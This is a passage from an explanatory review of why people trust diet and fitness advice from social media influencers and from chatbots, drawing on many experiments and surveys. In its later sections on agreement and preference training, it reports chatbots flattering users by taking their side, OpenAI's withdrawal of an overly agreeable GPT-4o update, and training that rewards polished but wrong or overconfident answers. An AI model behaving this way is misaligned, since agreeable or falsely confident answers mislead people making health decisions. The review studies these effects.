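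People also follow accounts for reasons other than believing them. The women Shine and colleagues interviewed mostly preferred nutrition information from qualified professionals, yet they followed more people without such qualifications. They used social media mainly to switch off, find recipes and keep in touch. In *TikTok as a Source of Health Information and Misinformation for Young Women* (2024), a US survey, respondents rated the credibility of health information from professionals at 5.16 out of 7 and information from general users at 3.95. Young participants in *Media literacies, platform imaginaries and mental health influencers* (2026) called TikTok "very unserious" and did not expect to learn about mental health there. A large following is therefore weak evidence that followers believe an influencer's health claims.

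### Parasocial relationships

Followers who come only for the recipes may still grow attached to the person who cooks them. This attachment is called a parasocial relationship, a one-sided emotional bond with a media figure, who usually doesn't know the follower exists. According to *Associations between fitness social media exposure and exercise adherence* (2026), such bonds grow through repeated exposure, and fitness influencers encourage them by documenting their training, meals, physical changes and daily lives. After watching an influencer's posts for two years, a follower may feel that she knows him. She has some evidence about him, such as how often he promotes products, but he chose nearly everything she has seen.

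Trust in a person can affect how people judge information that the person passes on. *Social Media for Public Health* describes a survey experiment on Facebook with 1,489 adults. When a public figure they trusted shared an article on diabetes, 51 percent considered it trustworthy and well reported, compared with 34 percent when someone they did not trust shared the same article. The experiment had no neutral sharer for comparison, so the gap could come from trust in one person or distrust of the other.

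Folkvord, Roes and Bevelander (2020), in *Promoting healthy foods in the new digital era on Instagram*, tested familiarity more directly with 154 followers of a popular Dutch fitness influencer. Half saw a post in which she recommended an invented vegetable cottage cheese. The other half saw a similar-looking but fictitious woman recommend it. Participants felt more trust in and friendship with the influencer they followed, and those who reported stronger feelings of trust and friendship were more willing to buy the product.

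Folkvord and colleagues concluded that a warm relationship with followers is crucial to promoting a healthy product, but their estimates support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. Seeing the real influencer instead of a stranger made followers feel friendlier towards the woman they saw, which raised their intention to buy by 0.747. However, among people who felt equally friendly towards her, those who saw the real influencer were less willing to buy, by 0.710. The two effects add up to 0.037, so using the real influencer made almost no difference overall. Followers may have liked their influencer more but also recognised that her post was an advertisement.

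### The fitness-video survey

Yin, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Social Media Fitness Videos*, examined which qualities of fitness influencers are associated with viewers' belief in their videos. They surveyed 367 people in China who had exercised with these videos. Participants rated influencers' expertise, attractiveness and trustworthiness (for example, whether they were sincere and honest). They also rated the quality of the content, how much they relied on other users' reviews and how credible they found the information.

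In the resulting model, trustworthiness and attractiveness predicted credibility, but expertise did not. The table gives each rating's simple correlation with credibility and its path coefficient, which is the predicted difference in credibility, in standard deviations, when that rating is one standard deviation higher and the other four stay the same.

| Rating | Correlation with credibility | Path coefficient |
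|---|---|---|
| Content quality | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Reliance on other users' reviews | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Attractiveness | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Expertise | 0.83 | 0.04 (not significant) |

On its own, expertise went with credibility at least as closely as trustworthiness did. It lost its predictive power only after the adjustment, because people who thought an influencer was an expert also tended to give high ratings for everything else. Expertise and content quality, for instance, correlated at 0.88. The published correlations are enough to work out what happens to expertise (E) as a predictor of credibility (C) when only content quality (Q) stays constant:

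(r_EC − r_QC × r_EQ) / (1 − r_EQ²) = (0.831 − 0.884 × 0.882) / (1 − 0.882²) ≈ 0.23.

One adjustment reduces the figure from 0.83 to 0.23, and adjusting for the other three ratings reduces it to 0.04. Viewers may still consider expertise but infer it from the content, as the Missouri students inferred a speaker's expertise from strong arguments. The content scale also included ratings of accuracy and reliability, which are close to ratings of credibility.

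A survey of this kind cannot prove that a sincere manner or an attractive body makes people believe a trainer. People who already enjoy a trainer's videos may for that reason rate the trainer as honest, good-looking and accurate, which would produce the same correlations. The survey also left out people who had never exercised with a video, including any whom the trainers had put off.

Experiments suggest that credentials have less influence on social media than one might expect. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies of health information in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* and found that experts were only marginally more persuasive than non-experts. Expertise had a much clearer effect when Meinert and Krämer presented it as a plus sign with no message to read. In a real post, readers also weigh the poster's face, manner and words.

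### Experiments on a sincere manner

König and Jucks (2019), in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, found that openly expressing enthusiasm reduced a writer's credibility, although they had expected it to help. They showed 270 German students a reply in a mock health forum, in which a man explained how researchers combine brain scans with artificial intelligence. He introduced himself as either a university scientist or an industry lobbyist. In half of the replies, he added remarks about how fascinating and ingenious he found the work.

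König and Jucks found that enthusiasm lowered the credibility of a writer's information from 5.11 to 4.48 on a seven-point scale. It also made him seem less expert and more manipulative, with manipulation ratings rising from 2.70 to 3.85. Ratings of his integrity and goodwill fell when he was presented as a scientist, but not when he was presented as a lobbyist. König and Jucks suggest that enthusiasm doesn't fit readers' image of a rational scientist, or that a neutral question leads readers to expect a neutral answer. People who choose an energetic trainer may have other expectations, so the result may not extend to exercise videos.

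A personal style of speech had little effect on trust in an experiment with a nutrition video. Zimmermann and Jucks (2018), in *Investigating the Role of Communication for Information Seekers' Trust-Related Evaluations*, showed 124 participants a video about six nutrition myths, including the belief that too many eggs are harmful. The same woman gave the same information either formally or in a personal style typical of YouTube, with many uses of "I" and "you". The style made no significant difference to how credible participants found the information. The speaker seemed slightly more benevolent in the personal version (2.63 against 2.94, where lower is better). This difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03) but would not have been in a conventional two-sided test.

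Participants responded more to what she said about the evidence. They found her explanations slightly less credible when she described the findings as unclear than when she confirmed or rejected a myth. Admitting uncertainty may therefore make a poster seem less credible. But the unclear findings were about coffee and diet drinks, while the clear ones were about other foods, so the topics could also explain the difference.

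The speaker also said "I" without claiming that eggs had left her own cholesterol unchanged, so the experiment tested a way of talking that a chatbot could easily copy, not the effect of a testimonial. An experiment by Yilmaz and Johnston, summarised in a review by Jenkins and colleagues, came closer to testing testimonials because it used language about personal experience. Its 257 student participants found personal posts more competent and trustworthy on Facebook than on Twitter, and the reverse for factual, data-based posts, so a style that seems sincere on one platform may seem out of place on another.

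None of these experiments measured authenticity, and neither did any in the review by Jenkins and colleagues, which covered work up to March 2019. Some of the same researchers then made a first attempt in *Strategies to Improve Health Communication* (Jenkins, Ilicic and colleagues, 2020). They showed 149 Australian business students one real Instagram post by a dietitian and one by a fitness influencer. They expected the influencer to seem more authentic, but the dietitian scored slightly higher, at 3.98 against 3.79 out of five. The dietitian had written about body image and the influencer about her relationship with her partner. The posts differed in too many ways for the study to establish what made either seem authentic, and it could not establish whether authenticity makes people believe advice about food.

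A later TikTok experiment by Heiss and colleagues, included in the review by Simmonds and colleagues, varied some of these signs of credibility. Its 956 American participants watched either a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom or a more smartly dressed one who introduced themselves as a clinical psychologist. Participants found the casual speaker a more credible source but rated the content of the two videos about the same. The topic was depression and suicide, where viewers may particularly value a sense of shared experience. Because clothes, setting and credentials all changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of an unpolished look. A more informative experiment would vary only a personal story or only the polish of a diet post, and then measure belief in the advice.

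### Honest posters can be wrong

Sincerity is evidence that a poster is not lying. It doesn't show that he is right, and how much it helps a reader depends on how common dishonesty is. Let h be the share of posters who honestly report what they believe, k the share of honest posters' advice that is correct, and d the share of dishonest posters' advice that is correct. A reader who cannot tell the two groups apart receives correct advice with probability hk + (1 − h)d. If she could identify the honest posters perfectly and listened only to them, the probability would rise to k, a gain of

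(1 − h)(k − d).

Suppose honest posters are right half the time and dishonest ones a fifth of the time. If 90 percent of posters are honest, filtering out every dishonest poster raises the share of correct advice from 47 to 50 percent. If only half are honest, as might be true of people selling supplements, it raises the share from 35 to 50 percent. Sincerity is worth checking when someone has a product to sell, but half of the advice from honest posters is still wrong.

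In practice, detection is far from perfect. A story about a bad blood test is easy to invent, and an AI-generated presenter can tell it too. Someone can also be sincere and still be selling something. The review *Prescription Drug Promotion by Social Media Influencers* (2026) cites a study of patients who promote medicines online. They wanted to support other patients, but they often blurred the line between their own experience and marketing.

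Even a true story may be weak evidence that the advice works, because people whose diets fail are less likely to post about them. Suppose 1,000 people try a diet. If it works, 200 of them lose a lot of weight, and if it is useless, 50 do so anyway for other reasons. Someone who picked one of the 1,000 at random and learned that this person had lost a lot of weight would have good evidence for the diet, since that outcome is four times as likely if the diet works. But if only those who succeed post, and a platform shows her one of their stories, she would see a success whether or not the diet works, so the story gives her almost no evidence about it.

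A lean body raises the same problem. People with the most impressive bodies may be the most likely to become fitness influencers, whatever they eat, and years of training may affect their appearance more than the breakfast they recommend. Their results may also not apply to the reader. Zimmermann and Jucks's video rejected the general claim that eggs are harmful, but added that some studies had found more cardiovascular disease among people with diabetes who ate many eggs. An influencer without diabetes could report his own cholesterol honestly and still mislead a follower with diabetes.

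### What experience is good for

Defenders of lived experience can reply that much of what people want from a fitness account has nothing to do with trials. Simmonds and colleagues note that patients and carers acquire practical knowledge, and that their suggestions can be more specific than a professional's advice. The young Australians studied by Lim and colleagues wanted inspiration and instructions they could follow, such as how to do an exercise or cook a meal. Someone who has fitted training around night shifts may know more about doing so than a physiologist who has not.

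Motivation to exercise may also depend more on who gives the advice than on the evidence behind it. *The Impact of Fitness Influencers on a Social Media Platform* (2023) reports that, among 416 people surveyed in China who exercised via social media, those with stronger parasocial relationships with influencers had stronger intentions to exercise. The survey cannot show that these relationships caused the stronger intentions, and people who intend to exercise do not always do so. But if a likeable trainer gets people to take a brisk walk, they benefit even if some of the trainer's explanations are wrong.

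This reply works best for advice that a reader can test quickly and with little risk. She can find out within a week whether she likes a recipe or whether a routine fits into her lunch break. She can't tell from her own experience whether eating eggs every day will damage her arteries. But the same person often gives both kinds of advice, so an influencer who has taught her to make a good omelette may also seem a reliable authority on how many eggs she can safely eat.

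## Fluency, length, confidence and references in chatbot answers

A chatbot has no kitchen and no blood test of its own, so the woman with high cholesterol cannot judge its advice by the signs of sincerity she looks for in an influencer. Suppose she tells it her age and her medication and asks whether she can keep eating eggs. It might produce an answer like this invented one, followed by two numbered links:

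> At 52, and with the statin you already take, you can safely eat one egg a day. Dietary cholesterol has only a modest influence on blood cholesterol in most individuals, whereas saturated fat has a considerably greater effect. To protect your heart:
>
> - cook eggs in olive oil instead of butter
> - replace bacon with vegetables

The six remaining cues are the answer's smooth prose, orderly layout, length that suggests careful thought, confident tone ("you can safely eat"), references, and mention of her personal details, namely her age and her statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. None of these would alert her that the answer leaves out the possible added risk of eating many eggs for people with diabetes.

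People also get AI-generated answers without opening a chatbot. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 Google searches in each of seven countries, and 51 percent of the health queries returned one.

The text itself can lead people to trust an answer more, apart from its stated source. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information written by either human professionals or a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. They varied the source labels separately, so some were false. On average, participants trusted the model's text more. But the two sets of texts may have differed in length, clarity and accuracy at once, so the comparison cannot show which cue mattered.

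### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a message. Psychologists think it affects belief because people notice the ease but not its source. Familiar statements are easy to process, so readers tend to take ease as a sign that they have seen a claim before. A claim that sounds familiar also seems widely shared, which triggers the bandwagon heuristic even without a like count. In one experiment, people who read the same opinion several times thought more people held it, even when a single person had repeated it.

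Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read, without repeating them. On a white screen, 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". They judged statements true more often when the text was in high-contrast red or blue than in paler colours such as yellow, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two online studies that found no such effect, although participants read the high-contrast statements faster. Making a claim easier to see may therefore do little or nothing for its credibility.

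Repetition has a larger and better-established effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as more truthful, by 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The size of the effect varied widely between studies.

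The experiments in the meta-analysis were not about chatbots, but they suggest that a chatbot answer's tidy layout matters less than what the reader has heard before. If our reader has already seen the influencer's claim about eggs, the chatbot's version will sound familiar. She may count it as independent confirmation even if both come from the same web page. An answer also repeats the claim if it gives its verdict in the first line and again in the last.

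Ease of reading may also affect whether people try something, apart from whether they believe it. When psychologists printed the same neck exercises in two fonts, readers of the difficult font expected the routine to take 15.1 minutes, while readers of the clear one expected 8.2 and were more willing to add it to their day. In another experiment, researchers asked readers how many animals Moses took on the Ark. Only 7 percent noticed that it should have been Noah when the font was easy to read, compared with 40 percent when it was hard. The colour result failed to replicate, which is a reason for caution about these font experiments too. If they hold, smooth presentation could make an exercise plan more appealing and its mistakes harder to notice.

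### Fluent prose can be hard to read

Chatbot writing can be hard to read even when it is fluent, meaning grammatical and smooth. *BMJ Group's Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) summarises an audit of 250 answers from five chatbots on subjects that included nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two questions. Every readability score was in the "difficult" range, suited to college graduates. The audit also found many errors and poor references, though it used prompts designed to stress-test the chatbots.

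The auditors used the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Higher scores mean easier text, and anything below 50 counts as difficult. The second sentence of the egg answer has 21 words and 48 syllables, and scores about −8. It could be rewritten as: "For most people, the cholesterol in food changes blood cholesterol only a little. Saturated fat changes it much more." That version has 19 words and 33 syllables in two sentences, and scores 50. Both versions are grammatical, and a reader in a hurry might call both well written. The formula uses only the length of words and sentences, so a high score doesn't show that a text makes sense.

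If chatbot answers are difficult to read, processing fluency doesn't fully explain why people trust them. Readers may skim the hard sentence and take in only the easy parts, the opening verdict and the two bullet points. Or the long words may increase trust by making the writer seem expert, much as strong arguments made the speaker seem more qualified to the Missouri students. Difficult words can also frighten people. In one experiment, participants thought invented food additives were more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce, such as "Hnegripitrom". Researchers would have to give people easy and difficult versions of the same diet answer to find out which of these tendencies is stronger.

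### Length and certainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length and certainty of a model's answers separately. Participants read an exam or trivia question with the model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model). Others had a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is" before the answer.

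Longer explanations made participants more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. Steyvers and colleagues measured that ability as the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would give 0.5.

The models' own probabilities for their answers, which users normally don't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. So the models had usable information about which answers were unreliable, but readers got little of it from the explanations.

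Wording can convey some of that information. In the same experiments, participants were most confident in answers that began with "I am sure", less confident in those with "somewhat sure" and least confident in those with "not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's own probability, participants' confidence followed the accuracy of the answers more closely. However, the participants did not answer more exam questions correctly themselves, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. The questions were also not requests for health advice, and the participants had no personal stake in them.

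According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the wording of language models' answers systematically fails to convey how uncertain the answers are, and people may rely too much on wrong answers as a result.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for the other four. In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

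The questions had two possible answers and the AI was right half the time, so a group's discrimination can be calculated from its accuracy. If participants accept a share A of the AI's correct answers and a share B of its wrong ones, their accuracy is (A + 1 − B)/2, and their discrimination, A − B, is twice their accuracy minus one. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from the published percentages, which are statistical estimates.

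| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 28 points |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 46 points |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 36 points |
| No AI answers | 58.4% (gave the same answer unprompted) | 74.2% | n/a |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. General hedges had effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy to participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted many.

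Readers cannot use hedges unrelated to accuracy to decide which answers to doubt. The hedges seem to have worked by making people more careful in general, since participants in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6 percent) as on answers with one (75.7 percent). They also searched the internet more often when they saw a hedge. Extra care is worthwhile when half of the answers are wrong. With a chatbot that is right 95 times in 100, the same random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct advice, and might lead some to reject it.

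Chatbot developers who display uncertainty honestly may also lose users to those who don't. Participants who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again. Li and Aral similarly found that trust fell when they coloured parts of AI search answers to show the model's certainty, even when they marked high-certainty passages in green as well as low-certainty ones in orange. The drop was significant for a question about how often adults need vaccines.

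### References that few readers open

Seeing evidence can make people more confident even when they reach the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using AI explanations or retrieved passages were still fairly confident when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw passages were more confident than those who saw only an explanation, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

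Most readers never see the evidence behind the links under an answer. In an experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral found that reference links made people trust AI search answers more, equally so whether the links were valid or were broken, irrelevant or invented. This result is an average across nine questions, mostly about public policy. For the vaccine question, the one closest to personal health advice, links did not significantly raise trust. Results for a single question are less precise than the average, so links could still have a modest effect on health answers.

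In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer had no references, one or five. Some participants got references from a web search on the answer, and others got references picked at random from earlier participants' questions. On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without references, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

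Ding and colleagues report that even random references increased trust, but their estimates support this only weakly. A valid reference raised trust by 0.394 points, and a random one raised it by 0.268 points less, a gain of 0.126. That gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the first two figures. The analysis also treated the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

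It is also unclear why answers with random references were trusted less than answers with valid ones. Each reference appeared as a bare number, and participants saw the web address only if they held the mouse over it, which they did for about one answer in ten. For the rest, valid and random references looked the same. For checking alone to lower average trust by 0.268, it would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by nearly three points. Yet answers whose random references were checked still had an average trust of 7.55. Most of the gap between valid and random references may therefore be a chance difference between the groups. If so, most of the references' effect on trust came from the displayed number, and very little from what it linked to.

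A reader who looks at the references can still go wrong. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues described assuming that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. This is the consistency heuristic, which helps only if the page is independent of the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which used medical questions, broken or irrelevant links made some participants realise that the model was inventing things. A working link to a respectable page that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because someone has to read the page.

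### Fit and agreement

A chatbot can repeat a reader's details without using them. The egg answer mentions the reader's age and her statin, which makes it seem to be about her. She could test this by asking again without the statin, or with diabetes added. If the advice stays at one egg a day each time, her details changed only the wording. An influencer's post isn't based on her details either, but the influencer doesn't claim to have considered her case.

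People may also trust answers more when they agree with them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants trusted answers to political questions about 0.3 points more than other answers. The researchers suggest that people phrased these questions in line with their own views and got answers that agreed with them, though they did not test this. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of agreement directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, using questions about personal conflicts. People rated a chatbot's responses as better, and trusted it more, when it took their side. If the same is true of diet advice, someone who asks "Eggs are fine for cholesterol, aren't they?" would trust a chatbot more if it said yes.

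### Approval during training

Chatbots write in this way partly because people have rewarded them for it. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and then developers adjust it with human preferences. In the standard method, the model writes two answers, A and B, to the same question, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that

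P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose A half the time. If A leads by one point, the prediction rises to 73 percent, and if it leads by two, to 88 percent. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The formula doesn't measure truth, so accuracy raises the score only to the extent that raters recognise and prefer it. The same is true of length and a confident tone.

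A simple case shows when this goes wrong. Suppose raters compare a plain answer that is right with a polished one that is wrong. They notice the error with probability s, and then choose the plain answer. When they miss the error, they choose the polished answer with probability q. The wrong answer wins a share (1 − s)q of the comparisons, and gets the higher score if that share is more than half, which happens when

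s < 1 − 1/(2q).

With q = 0.7, the threshold is about 29 percent. Raters who catch a smaller share of errors than that will train the reward model to score the wrong answer higher. A rater who spends a minute on a question about cholesterol may well miss most of the errors, for the same reasons our reader would.

Research suggests that preference training rewards surface features. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual reward with one that measured only length, and still obtained most of the improvement that preference training normally brings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

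Preference training is therefore a form of endorsement, even though the chatbot's answer has no like count. A crowd of raters has approved of this way of writing, but not of this particular answer about eggs. The reader never sees how many raters there were, what they knew about nutrition or which answers they were choosing between. Someone who distrusts likes can ignore the number under an influencer's photo, but she can't separate the raters' approval from the answer's wording.

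Showing other users' approval of AI answers affects trust in them. Li and Aral told some participants what share of users had found an answer helpful, using random figures from either 65 to 95 percent or 5 to 35 percent. The low figures reduced trust compared with the high ones on most topics, including vaccines. Unlike a like count, these percentages also showed what share of users had withheld approval, which may be why they affected trust.

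### When good presentation is evidence

The case against these cues can be overstated. An orderly answer helps readers find the part that applies to them, and a longer one has room for exceptions, such as those for people with diabetes. Raters may prefer such answers because they are better. Rating is also more demanding than liking a post, since a rater has to compare two answers, and some developers employ doctors or other specialists to do it. Developers can also reward models for correct answers to questions that a computer can check. When a model can produce the right answer, it doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy for polish, because an answer with both will usually score highest.

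Good presentation may help people choose between chatbots, because a company with the money and skill to make its chatbot write well has probably also made it more accurate. A chatbot that writes clumsily therefore deserves some suspicion. But a reader usually has one chatbot and wants to know which of its answers to believe. If all the answers are equally well written, the quality of the writing can't help them decide, however accurate the chatbot is on average.

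Expressed certainty is the most promising exception, because developers can make it vary with accuracy. Results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people would understand such wording. A chatbot could state firmly that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, but say that it is less sure whether a daily egg is safe for someone with diabetes. The reader would then know to ask her doctor about the egg. This works only if preference training does not penalise the chatbot for sounding unsure.

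## Whether labels and warnings change trust in AI advice

Our reader is more likely to find a fixed line at the bottom of the screen, such as "AI can make mistakes", than a hedge that varies with the chatbot's certainty. On social media, a post about eggs may carry a label marking it as AI-generated, and both Chinese rules and the European Union's AI Act call for such labels. Both the warning and the label are worded the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so they can't help her tell good advice from bad. They could still change how much she trusts AI advice in general, or how carefully she reads it.

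### Two opposite predictions

If people use the machine heuristic, labeling advice as machine-generated should raise their trust in it. They reason that a program follows fixed procedures, has no feelings or financial interests, and draws on more data than anyone could read, so its advice should be objective and precise.

Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a person's judgment to a program's, predicts the reverse. People with this aversion think machines overlook what is particular about each case. They may let software count the calories in an omelette but want a person to decide whether they should eat it, given their medical history.

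Diet advice can prompt both reactions because it involves general facts, such as whether saturated fat raises cholesterol, as well as personal decisions. Whether our reader should give up her usual breakfast depends on her body, her medication and how much she would miss it. The same label could therefore reassure some readers and put off others, so its average effect could be close to zero even if it influenced many people. Readers who don't notice the label won't have either reaction.

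### A label that few readers remembered

In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) tested a label on nutrition advice with 774 German adults. Each participant read one short ChatGPT answer about diets, supplements or snacks. A nutrition scientist had checked the answers, and the researchers used them without corrections. For about half the participants, a line directly below the text read: "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The others saw no source.

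Trust averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the label and 5.38 without it, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.28 standard deviations to a rise of 0.01, so the label is unlikely to have caused a large loss of trust but may have caused a small one. The label also made no significant difference to how interesting or comprehensible people found the text, or to whether they intended to act on it.

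Most of the difference came from the text about diets, where trust fell from 5.48 to 5.01. For supplements it fell only from 5.40 to 5.31, and for snacks it rose slightly. This variation between topics was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). It may be due to chance, or readers may be warier of AI advice about their whole diet than about a snack.

The average effect may be small because few readers took in the label. When König and colleagues asked about it later, 41.5 percent of the labelled group (159 of 383 people) said the text had mentioned a source, and only 135 named ChatGPT or AI. If the label affected only those 135 people, an average drop of 0.17 points across the whole group would mean a drop among them of

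0.17 × 383/135 ≈ 0.48 points.

That would be a substantial effect, hidden because most people missed the label, but the direct comparison does not confirm it. Trust did not differ significantly between people who remembered the label, people who were shown it but did not remember it, and people who were never shown one (p = 0.12). Those who remembered it were less willing to share the text than those who did not (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7), but they also had more education and knew more about nutrition, which could explain the difference. Some people may also have noticed the label and then forgotten it, because they were asked about it only after rating the text and retelling it in a message.

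The ratings show no sign that the label appealed to some readers and put others off. Opposite reactions would have made the ratings more varied, but their standard deviation was 1.25 with the label and 1.28 without it. Because so few people remembered the label, the study could still have missed a moderate split.

People also tend to leave out the AI label when they pass advice on. König and colleagues asked participants to retell the text in a WhatsApp message to a friend, and only 17 of the 569 people who wrote one (3 percent) mentioned AI. The 569 include people who had seen no label, although the researchers describe the 3 percent as a share of those who noticed it. If all 17 remembered the label, and if people who remembered it were as likely as everyone else to write a message, then about 17 percent of the writers who knew the text came from AI mentioned it.

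### When the alternative is an expert

König and colleagues compared an AI label with no label. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) found in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* that labels have a larger effect when the alternative is a human expert. They showed 1,502 American adults three conversations, in which one person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, another whether to go to an emergency room with chest discomfort, and a third whether to freeze her eggs. The advice came from a registered nurse replying through a patient portal, from ChatGPT, or from an "AI nurse", which the researchers described as a system trained on medical data.

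Across the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations, participants rated the nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. They were also slightly more inclined to say that the person should take the nurse's advice (3.36 out of 4, against 3.22 for ChatGPT's and 3.20 for the AI nurse's). They still rated all three sources above the midpoint for competence.

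Describing the AI nurse's medical training gave it no significant advantage over ChatGPT. Each participant saw only one source, so they could not compare a specialist program with a general one. ChatGPT may also have benefited from its fame, as the reputation heuristic predicts. Participants with more experience of AI tools rated all the sources somewhat higher, including the human nurse.

Other experiments that compare AI with an expert had similar results. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the label affected trust more than the true author did. Texts labelled as coming from human professionals scored 4.04 out of 5 for trust, and texts labelled as AI scored 3.82. AI-written texts with a human label scored highest, at 4.07, and human-written texts with an AI label scored lowest, at 3.76.

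An earlier experiment by Reis and colleagues (2024) compared advice from a chatbot, a physician, and a physician working with AI. According to König and colleagues, people considered the advice less reliable and were less willing to follow it when they believed AI was involved.

A German experiment from February 2024 tested the reasoning behind the machine heuristic more directly. Researchers showed 1,059 adults the same accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed to either a chatbot or a scientist. Participants considered the scientist more objective and trustworthy, and the scientist's information more credible. The researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more because they would see it as more objective. Landrum and colleagues found no difference in how much political bias participants saw in the machines' and the nurse's advice on egg freezing, though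 they had expected participants to see less in the machines' advice.

The table compares the effect of an AI label in these experiments. The last column is approximate because the experiments used different scales and designs.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Lower rating with the AI label | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | No source | 0.17 of 7 points | 0.14 |
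| Landrum and colleagues (ChatGPT) | Nurse | 0.32 of 5 points | 0.3 |
| Sunscreen experiment | Scientist | 0.42 of 7 points | 0.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Human professionals | 0.22 of 5 points | 0.4 |

Part of the larger gap may come from the expert label raising trust rather than the AI label lowering it. König and colleagues cite a vaccination study in which an expert label led to better ratings than either an AI label or no source. An unlabelled text about eggs could have come from anyone, so readers who learn that ChatGPT wrote it may not trust it much less.

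Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who could not name the source, so everyone in their results had noticed the label. The difference between König's figure and theirs could therefore reflect the alternative source, attention to the label, or both. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing a nurse, a chatbot and no source while making sure that everyone noticed the label.

Whether people trust AI advice less than human advice therefore depends on what else they could consult. Our reader probably trusts her doctor more than a chatbot. But if she is choosing between a chatbot and an anonymous web page, a label saying the advice came from AI may hardly change how much she trusts it.

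### Advice that fits what readers expect

Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice was intuitive. In the cholesterol conversation, the intuitive advice was to cut down on saturated fat, and the counterintuitive advice was that full-fat dairy was fine but carbohydrates should be reduced. The researchers regarded both as accurate. Across the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations, intuitive advice scored 3.46 out of 5 for credibility and counterintuitive advice scored 3.12. The gap did not depend significantly on whether a person or a machine gave the advice.

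Landrum and colleagues concluded from this that the content of a message matters more than its source. That holds less well for diet than for emergencies. The credibility gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was 0.48 points for chest pain but only 0.20 for cholesterol, less than the average gap of 0.32 between the nurse and ChatGPT. For diet advice, the source seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the advice was intuitive.

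The gap may also have been larger for chest pain partly because the intuitive advice was safer. It was to seek emergency care, while the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Wrongly staying at home could be fatal, which is far worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. The results for this conversation therefore don't separate the effect of intuition from that of caution.

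Readers who prefer advice that matches their expectations are using the self-confirmation heuristic. It helps them only if correct advice matches those expectations more often than incorrect advice does. Suppose they accept a share a of the advice that fits their expectations and a share b of the advice that doesn't. Let f be the share of correct advice that fits, and g the share of incorrect advice that fits. They then accept b + (a − b)f of the correct advice and b + (a − b)g of the incorrect advice, which makes their discrimination

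A − B = (a − b)(f − g).

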